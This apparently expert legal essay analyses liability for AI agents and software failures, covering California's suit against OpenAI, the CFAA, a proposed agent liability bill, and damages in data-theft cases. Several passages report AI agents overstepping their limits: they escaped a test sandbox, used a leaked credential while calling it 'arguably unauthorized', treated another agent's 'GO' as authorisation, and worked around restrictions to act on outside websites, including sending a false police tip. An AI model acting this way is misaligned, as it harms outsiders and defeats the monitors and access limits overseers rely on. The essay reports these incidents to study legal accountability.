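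The state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 to the public. Only incidents that happened by July could help show what OpenAI knew then. The gap between the two figures could support the claim that OpenAI misled the public, regardless of when the incidents happened.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab". This reply appeals to industry custom, which a jury may disregard. If the other companies identified the problem before July, the reply also supports the state's claim that the danger was foreseeable.

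### The federal hacking statute

Hugging Face could sue under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which lets a victim with at least $5,000 in losses claim damages. But most claims under the Act require that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation.

*United States v. Morris* (1991) shows what this intent involves. A graduate student released a program that spread between computers much faster than he expected and crashed many of them. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction because he had meant the program to enter computers he had no right to use, even though he had not meant to cause damage. No one has shown that anyone at OpenAI meant its agents to enter Hugging Face. OpenAI did mean them to attack the software in its own sandbox, but a company is free to attack its own software, so a court would have no unlawful intent to apply to the Hugging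 Face break-in.

The CFAA also bars civil suits under the Act for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software, so a victim can't sue a company under it for designing an agent or a sandbox badly. The bar doesn't affect negligence claims under state law. According to Roll Call, the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that those claims, and the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair practices, could hold AI companies accountable where the hacking statutes can't. He also urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable.

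### Careless, reckless or an intruder

These choices affect ordinary businesses as well as AI laboratories. Suppose the booking company wins a new dental practice as a client and asks its coding agent to copy the practice's appointments from a rival booking service. The agent has no login, but it finds a password that one of the rival's employees accidentally published, signs in and copies the appointments. Nobody at the booking company suggested using the password.

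If the law treats the break-in as carelessness, the rival has to show that a reasonable company would have limited the agent's access or written a more careful request. A small business that used the vendor's normal settings might win. The vendor would be harder to defend, because it knows how its agent behaves when the agent gets stuck. If the rival's loss is purely financial, the rival would probably need something like Ramakrishnan's wider duty.

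A plaintiff could realistically claim recklessness if the agent had done the same thing a month earlier and the manager had read the log but left the agent's access unchanged. Recklessness could expose the company to punitive damages.

The third approach would attribute the agent's apparent purpose to the company. Because the agent used somebody else's password to enter a system, the company would be treated as having done so knowingly, even the first time. Employers are already liable for some deliberate wrongs by employees when those wrongs arise from their work, and the agent had been assigned to copy the appointments.

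Coding agents produce some evidence for this approach, because they often write out their reasoning. During the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI reports, one agent wrote that using a leaked credential was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. A human employee who wrote that would be in serious trouble. Another agent had doubts about running code on Hugging Face's system but went ahead when a fellow agent posted "GO", which it took as authorisation. In a human, that might count as an honest mistake. A third agent called the activity "clearly unethical" and refused to join in. There were about 700 agents, according to California's complaint, and a court would have to decide whose reasoning to treat as the company's.

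Attribution would also reward companies for building models that never consider whether they have permission. Such a model would leave no evidence of a guilty mind, so its maker would be safer in court than the maker of a model that recognises wrongdoing. Companies might also stop keeping their models' written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors depend on to catch misconduct. At the same Senate hearing, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety group Apollo Research asked Congress to require companies to preserve it. That requirement would be much easier to defend if the reasoning could be used as evidence of what happened and what staff could have seen, but wasn't enough by itself to convict the company.

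On the facts OpenAI admits, the case for carelessness is strong. OpenAI tested hacking skills with its monitor off after staff had seen agents reach the internet, and it resumed testing within days of an outage the agents had caused. Several state attorneys general took a similar view. The Iowa Attorney General said OpenAI "so badly managed a security test" that its tool attacked another company.

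Recklessness is harder to decide because different people knew different things. The team that saw agents on the internet in May knew the agents could reach outsiders. The on-call staff in June knew the agents were moving through OpenAI's network, but may have thought they endangered only OpenAI. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury add together what a bank's employees separately knew, but the jury also needed evidence that the bank was indifferent to its legal duties. OpenAI's quick return to testing is evidence of indifference, though its repairs in July are evidence against it. Internal messages could settle the question if they show that someone warned against resuming the tests and was overruled.

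The claim that OpenAI itself hacked Hugging Face is the weakest of the three. It would succeed if LASST found proof that somebody knew where the agents were going, or if the court accepted that it was enough to know they could reach the internet. The latter would be a very broad reading of section 502, since the statute also carries criminal penalties.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Hawley and Murphy announced their AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. It would amend the CFAA so that prosecutors and victims would no longer have to find a person who intended the break-in. A Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes the main provisions. Operators of agents would be liable for hacking damage they caused knowingly or recklessly. Developers would be liable if they lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have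 known, that their agent was capable of it. Both could face civil and criminal liability, and state attorneys general and the federal government could bring cases.

Two days before the announcement, Hawley had described a bill against "reckless design". The developer provision is much stricter, because "should have known" is a negligence standard. It would also be easy to prove that developers of the most capable models should have known, since they test these models for hacking ability. The argument in court would be about whether the safeguards were reasonable.

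OpenAI was both developer and operator in July. Under this bill, a prosecutor could rely on the missing monitor without proving that anyone foresaw an attack on Hugging Face. In the Australian gym case, the user who wanted a place in a class was the operator and probably wasn't reckless, so the vendor would have to defend its safeguards. The bill would not help the dental patients, because the agent that left out the ownership check did not hack anyone.

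The civil part of the bill fills a gap. The criminal part is more troubling, because criminal law seldom punishes people for failing to know something they should have known. One exception is *United States v. Park* (1975), in which the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a food warehouse, although he had delegated the cleaning. But he was fined $250, whereas Murphy has said that executives could go to prison under the bill. A fairer version would keep the negligence standard for damages and require at least recklessness for prison.

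### Anthropic's report and repeated warnings

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police marked the tip as spam but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

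A person who knowingly sends the police a false tip may be committing a crime, but it seems nobody at Anthropic knew about this one. The Hawley and Murphy bill wouldn't apply, because a false tip isn't hacking. Negligence law can deal with both incidents, because the test is what a careful company would have expected and done.

A court must judge foreseeability as of the time of the conduct. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, and Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. A company that gave a test model open internet access in June could say that such incidents were little known, unless its own logs recorded some, but a major developer that did so in October or later could not.

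The lawyers would also argue about how broadly to define the danger. Anthropic could say that a break-in at another company gave it no reason to expect a false police tip. But the harm only has to be foreseeable in kind, and both incidents involved a model acting on an outsider's system in a way its task didn't permit. That broader description seems right for deciding whether to restrict internet access, because that precaution prevents both, but it would be too broad for deciding whether Anthropic should have built a filter for police websites.

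Warnings change how much care is due by raising the probability of a break-in in the Hand formula. Suppose a break-in during a test would cost outsiders $10 million. A monitor would cost $100,000 and prevent 80% of break-ins, while pausing the test would cost $500,000 and prevent them all.

| What the company knows | Chance of a break-in | Expected loss | Loss the monitor prevents | Monitor due? | Pause due if the monitor stays off? |
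|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No similar incident anywhere | 0.1% | $10,000 | $8,000 | No | No |
| A competitor's agents have broken out | 2% | $200,000 | $160,000 | Yes | No |
| Its own agents have broken out | 10% | $1,000,000 | $800,000 | Yes | Yes |

Even in the last row, a company that runs the monitor can reasonably continue, because the remaining expected loss is only $200,000. A company that receives a warning must therefore respond in proportion, but it doesn't have to stop work.

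How a company responds to one incident also largely determines whether a later one is reckless. Anthropic's suspension of internet access is good evidence that it took the risk seriously. If it restored access without changing anything else and Claude then broke into a hospital, a claim of recklessness would be much stronger than any claim over the July tip. Anthropic would have known the specific risk from its own models, whereas a deployer may only have read that such incidents happen.

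The warnings so far justify modest precautions by deployers. A business that gives an agent open internet access and a folder of stored passwords can no longer say that nobody expected the agent to misuse them. But almost all the published incidents come from AI companies' own tests, often with safeguards off, and OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under ChatGPT's normal settings. A deployer faces less risk if it keeps those protections on, because switching them off brings it closer to the conditions of the July test.

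## Whether victims can prove the cause and recover their losses

A claimant who proves that a company was careless must also show that the carelessness caused a loss and that the law compensates that kind of loss. In data theft cases, these steps are often harder than proving carelessness.

### Would more care have prevented the loss?

Courts usually require the claimant to show that, more likely than not, the loss would not have happened if the defendant had been careful.

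A company may argue that a human programmer could have made the same mistake. The strength of that defense depends on what the claimant says the company did wrong. In the earlier gift-card example, competent engineers leave the flaw in 60% of such tasks. If the card issuer argues that the shop should have hired an engineer, it loses, because the engineer would probably have made the mistake too. But if it argues that the shop should have tested simultaneous payments, the engineers' error rate is irrelevant, because that test would have exposed the flaw whoever wrote the code. The dental patients therefore have a stronger claim if they object to the missing test rather than the use of an agent.

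A claim against the agent's vendor is harder to prove. There is an even chance that its $2 million programme would have prevented the flaw, which is just short of the required "more likely than not". Some American states compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery when a doctor diagnoses them late. Under that approach the vendor would owe half the loss, but courts have mostly limited the approach to medical cases.

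Patients who suffer identity fraud must also link the fraud to this theft, since criminals may have taken the same details from a bank or a shop. In *Resnick v. AvMed* (2012), thieves took two laptops holding health insurance customers' details, and two customers discovered fraudulent accounts in their names 10 and 14 months later. A federal appeals court let them sue because the fraud used the same kinds of details as the laptops held, and both customers said they had been careful with their information. A dental patient could make the same argument if the fraud involved an insurance number from the booking site, but not if it involved a payment card that the site never stored.

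### When a crime breaks the chain

The booking company could also argue that the thief, not the missing check, caused the loss. Courts were once receptive to this argument. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad* (1910), gasoline leaked from a derailed railway car and a man struck a match. Kentucky's highest court held that the railway could be liable if he had been lighting a cigar, but not if he had meant to start a fire.

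Most courts now ask whether the crime was one of the dangers that made the defendant's conduct careless. In the English case *Stansbie v. Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house left the front door unlocked while he went out for wallpaper, and a thief stole jewellery. The decorator had to pay, because people lock doors to keep thieves out. An ownership check exists to keep strangers out of records, so the dental theft should not break the chain of causation either.

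Judges often wait until later in a case to decide whether an attacker's crime broke the chain of causation. *Negligence* (2026), a digest of a ruling in a ransomware case brought by the business Cavalry, reports that the judge wouldn't decide this at an early stage because the answer depended on how foreseeable the crime was. Waiting helps claimants, who can usually demand the defendant's documents once a case gets past that stage.

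The company's liability can also depend on how the thief later uses the data. In *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003), an information broker sold a woman's work address to a man who was stalking her, and he killed her as she left work. New Hampshire's Supreme Court held that such a broker owes a duty of care to the person whose details it sells, because stalking and identity theft are foreseeable. The booking page shows when and where a patient will be, so the company might well be liable for an attack outside the dentist's door. Its liability would be less certain if a burglar used the appointment times to find empty houses.

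The vendor can also argue that the booking company's failure to test broke the chain of causation. Courts usually treat a later party's ordinary carelessness as a reason to divide the loss, and vendors know that customers often skip tests. The argument would be much stronger if the company had found the flaw and left the page online.

### Who holds the evidence

Software leaves more records than most accidents do, but the victims hold almost none of them.

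| Record | What it can show | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's session log | What the engineer asked for, what the agent ran, which warnings appeared | The deployer, and sometimes the vendor |
| Commit history (the saved record of code changes) | Which lines changed, when, and under whose name | The deployer or its code host |
| Pull request | Who approved the change, and how quickly | The deployer or its code host |
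| Test results | Which tests ran before release | The deployer or its code host |
| Server access log | Which login opened which records | The deployer or its cloud host |
| Model test reports | How often the agent leaves out such checks | The vendor or model developer |

A name in the commit history doesn't prove who wrote a line, because an agent may submit work through the engineer's account. An approval doesn't prove that anyone read the change, and if it came 40 seconds after a 900-line change arrived, a jury can infer that the reviewer didn't read it.

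Evidence may also disappear before victims can get it. In federal court and many state courts, patients have to allege specific facts before they can demand documents, and they may have only a letter saying that someone accessed their information. An agent may delete its session logs automatically after a month or so. A company must keep relevant records once it expects a lawsuit, but routine deletion before anyone discovers the theft usually carries no penalty. Even if the company loses electronic records after that duty begins, a federal judge can tell the jury to assume they were unfavourable only if the company meant to keep them from the other side. The vendor may also retire the model, and then nobody can repeat the request to see how often that version made the mistake.

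Early demands to preserve evidence are therefore valuable. After the Hugging Face break-in, more than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to keep its documents, Axios reports. Private claimants can make the same request, and they should send it to the code host and the vendor as well as the deployer.

### Inferring carelessness from the event

Claimants can sometimes do without these records by relying on *res ipsa loquitur*, the inference behind Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule. It requires that the accident doesn't normally happen without carelessness, that the defendant controlled whatever caused it, and that the claimant didn't contribute to it. The law professor Anat Lior gives Axios the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light, where a court could find fault without examining the car's data.

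A data theft alone doesn't justify inferring carelessness, because skilled thieves also get into well-defended systems, but the particular flaw might. Suppose an agent leaves out the check that a record belongs to the user requesting it on 20% of pages, and 1,000 careful companies and 1,000 careless ones each have it write one page. The careless companies release 200 flawed pages. The careful ones test with two accounts and miss one flaw in 20, so they release 10. About 95% of the flawed pages come from careless companies, so a jury could fairly infer that the booking company was careless. The same flaw is much weaker evidence against the vendor, because even a careful vendor's agent makes this mistake.

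The control requirement is hard to meet when a deployer, a vendor and a host each blame the others. California's Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), where a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and couldn't know who had hurt him. The court allowed an inference of negligence against everyone who had been in charge of him, which forced them to explain their conduct. Other courts have followed the decision cautiously, but its reasoning suits a case where an agent deletes a customer's database and only the three companies have the logs.

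Companies can prepare for such an inference by documenting their controls. Monroy recommends this in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warning that jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected conduct as evidence of inadequate safeguards. A dated record of a two-account test would be a good answer to the calculation above.

### The economic loss rule

Even a clear case of carelessness may fail if the claimant lost only money. In *Spartan Steel v. Martin* (1973), contractors in England carelessly cut a cable that supplied power to a factory. The court awarded the factory £368 for metal that spoiled in the furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that metal, but nothing for the £1,767 in profit the factory lost because it couldn't melt more metal until the power returned.

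Musser gives two reasons for the rule. Between strangers, it prevents a momentary mistake from creating unlimited liability, since one power cut or faulty update can cost thousands of businesses money. Between parties to a contract, it stops a disappointed customer from using negligence law to get a better deal than the one it signed. Neither reason fits the dental patients well, because the booking company knew whose records it held and the patients had no chance to negotiate with it.

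The rule has exceptions. It doesn't protect a defendant who commits fraud, and it generally doesn't block malpractice claims against professionals. Many states also allow a claim if the defendant broke a duty that exists independently of any contract, which is how the hospital employees in *Dittman* succeeded. Musser notes that after thieves stole payment card data from the retailer Target, a federal judge examined the rule in 11 states and found that it did not plainly bar the customers' claims in six of them.

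Damage to property also takes a claim outside the rule, and courts are still deciding whether data counts as property. In the Cavalry case, the judge held that a "complete loss of electronic data" was tangible enough to be property damage. A business whose database an agent wipes could rely on that ruling, though a full backup would weaken its claim. The dental patients couldn't rely on it, because the thief copied their records and left the originals intact.

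### Whether a stolen record is an injury

In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit-reporting company had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals, and had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses. The US Supreme Court let only those 1,853 claim damages in federal court for the false flags. No outsider had seen the errors in the other 6,332 people's files, and the risk that someone might see them later was not enough to support a claim for damages.

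Stolen records fall between the two groups, because an outsider has them but may never use them. In *Webb v. Injured Workers Pharmacy* (2023), a federal appeals court let a woman sue even though nobody had yet misused her data. Thieves had targeted the pharmacy's records, someone had already filed a false tax return in another victim's name, and the woman had spent time protecting herself. The dental patients could make the same points, since their thief wrote a script to take everything.

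They could also avoid *TransUnion* by suing in a state court, because states set their own rules on who may sue. A defendant can move many class actions to federal court, but generally only if more than $5 million is at stake. The patients' losses come to $2.4 million.

Victims who are allowed to sue for negligence must still prove actual damage, and courts disagree about whether money spent on credit monitoring counts if no fraud follows. Some statutes avoid this problem by setting a fixed sum. California lets patients claim $1,000 each, without proof of loss, from a healthcare provider that negligently releases their medical information, so claims by 40,000 patients would total $40 million. The state also treats some health software companies as providers.

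California courts have read this statute narrowly. In *Sutter Health v. Superior Court* (2014), a thief stole a computer holding about four million patients' records, and the claim could have reached $4 billion. An appeals court rejected it because the plaintiffs didn't allege that anyone had looked at the records. The dental thief looked at one record and let a script copy the rest, so most of the patients' claims might fail for the same reason. Mass claims are also difficult in England. In *Lloyd v. Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court refused to let one man claim a uniform sum for about four million iPhone users without showing what each had suffered.

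### Delta v. CrowdStrike

Delta's lawsuit over the faulty CrowdStrike update tests how far a business customer can get past the economic loss rule. Delta's complaint relied on seven legal grounds, including breach of contract, gross negligence, computer trespass and product liability (Delta Air Lines, 2024). CrowdStrike asked the judge to apply the rule and limit Delta to claims under its contract (TechRadar, *Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike to go ahead after okay from Judge*).

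Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe dismissed only part of Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike. According to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*, her May 2025 order threw out the product liability and deceptive practices claims. The outlet says she also dismissed the fraud claim, but Reuters reports that she let a narrower version proceed, over a promise not to introduce an "unauthorized back door" into Delta's computers.

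The gross negligence claim survived on allegations that tests were missing and that CrowdStrike hadn't installed the update in stages, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. The trespass claim is based on a Georgia statute, and Delta alleges that CrowdStrike installed the update without Delta's knowledge or consent. A statutory duty doesn't depend on the contract, so a claim based on one can avoid the economic loss rule. CrowdStrike says the judge found no substantive support for the trespass claim beyond Delta's basic allegations, FOX 5 Atlanta reported.

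Delta still has to prove these claims, and there seems to have been no verdict or settlement as of early December 2026. CrowdStrike's lawyer told Reuters that any damages would be in the "single-digit millions of dollars". Delta puts its losses at about $500 million, so if the lawyer is right, Delta could win and recover less than 2% of them. CrowdStrike also disputes causation by blaming Delta's slow recovery on Delta's decisions. If Delta could have restored its flights in two days but took five, CrowdStrike might owe nothing for the last three.

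The passengers did worse. Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage* reports that in June 2025 a federal judge in Texas dismissed their claims for hotels, new flights and missed work. He held that the Airline Deregulation Act, which stops states from regulating airline services, blocked the claims against CrowdStrike just as it would have blocked claims against the airlines. The dental patients don't face this obstacle, because no comparable statute protects booking software.

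If a coding agent had written the faulty update, the gross negligence claim would hardly change, because a test on one computer would have caught the error whoever wrote it. The agent's log might strengthen the claim, for example if it recorded an engineer rejecting the agent's suggestion of a staged release. The trespass claim would be harder to prove if the agent had also decided on its own to send out the update, because Georgia's statute requires knowledge and intent, and Delta would have to prove that a person had both.

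### The MOVEit litigation

MOVEit is a program that organisations use to transfer large files. In May 2023 a criminal gang exploited an SQL injection flaw in it and stole personal data from many of its users. Victims sued the maker, Progress Software, and the organisations that had used it. A federal court in Massachusetts is handling the cases together.

In December 2024 Judge Allison Burroughs refused to end the litigation. Her court must follow *Webb*, which helps victims whose data nobody has yet misused. In summer 2025 she let negligence claims proceed against Progress and four groups of companies that had used MOVEit, according to Law360's *In re: MOVEit Customer Data Security Breach Litigation*. This helps the dental patients, because most MOVEit victims had no contract with Progress either, and a criminal had exploited the flaw. But the judge was deciding whether the allegations,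 if true, could support a claim, and nobody has yet proved that Progress was careless.

She narrowed the case again in January 2026. Progress Software (2026) told investors that the court had dismissed 23 of the 33 claims in the test cases, in whole or in part. The court set 29 September 2026 as the deadline for gathering evidence, more than three years after the theft. The parties have since been arguing over whether the victims can sue as a class. In mid-2026, Progress did not expect the litigation to end within a year.

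The settlements so far have come from companies that used MOVEit. Law360 lists $8.5 million from Nuance, a Microsoft subsidiary, for more than a million patients, which is less than $8.50 each. Bank of America and the accounting firm EY agreed to pay $2.5 million for nearly 200,000 people. Open Class Actions' *EY & Bank of America MOVEit Settlement* (2026) says each could claim $100 or their documented losses, plus two years of identity theft protection. Even before lawyers' fees, $2.5 million would cover only 25,000 payments of $100, so the settlement can pay those amounts only if most victims don't file a claim.

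Victims who continue to litigate may not recover more. Accellion, another maker of file transfer software, also faced a class action after a large data theft. In July 2026 a federal judge in California again limited the class to nominal damages, a token sum awarded for a wrong whatever the size of the loss, according to Law360's *Accellion Defeats Bid To Expand Classes In Data Breach Suit*.

If an agent had written the flawed part of MOVEit, Progress would have owed the same care in testing it. The victims could also have sued the agent's vendor, but they would have been one step further removed from the vendor than from Progress, and a court might have refused to extend the duty that far. It would have helped them that the flaw was a SQL injection. Tenzai's tests found none in agents' code, so an expert could argue that an agent that still makes this mistake is worse than its rivals. The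 same argument would not work for a missing ownership check, because agents commonly make that mistake.

### Who recovers what in the booking case

Suppose the stolen dental records include insurance numbers. Criminals use them to defraud 1,000 patients of $1,500 each, another 9,000 patients spend $100 each on monitoring, and the remaining 30,000 worry but lose no money. The patients' losses total $2.4 million, the figure used throughout. Each dental practice also spends $4,000 notifying its patients.

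| Claimant | Main obstacle | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Patient who lost $1,500 to fraud | Linking the fraud to this theft, and the economic loss rule | Up to $1,500 from the booking company in a state that follows *Dittman*, and otherwise perhaps nothing |
| Patient who spent $100 on monitoring | Whether the spending counts as damage | $100 or nothing, depending on the state |
| Patient who spent nothing | No loss that negligence law recognises | Nothing, unless a statute fixes a sum |
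| Dental practice | The economic loss rule, because it has a contract | $4,000 from the booking company under the contract, unless a cap reduces it |
| Booking company | Its own contract with the vendor | At most $1,200 from the vendor |

The dental practices might also try negligence, to escape a low cap. Credit unions tried something similar after thieves stole card data from the restaurant chain Chipotle and the credit unions had to replace cards and refund customers. According to the law firm Ellis & Winters, the credit unions relied on federal statutes to argue for a duty outside any contract. The practices could similarly point to HIPAA's security rule, but a court may well say that they should have negotiated a better contract. If their insurers pay the notification costs, the insurers can sue the booking company in their place, as one insurer is suing Progress.

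Even in their best case, the patients recover less than half of their losses. No sensible lawyer would take a single $1,500 claim that needs an expert witness, so the patients need a class action, and the company will object that each fraud has to be traced separately. Suppose the patients overcome that objection and win the full $2.4 million, but can collect only the company's $1 million insurance. Each patient then collects about 42% of their claim. After lawyers take a third, a patient who lost $1,500 receives about $417. If the court refuses to compensate spending on monitoring, the same patient receives about $667, because fewer people share the insurance money.
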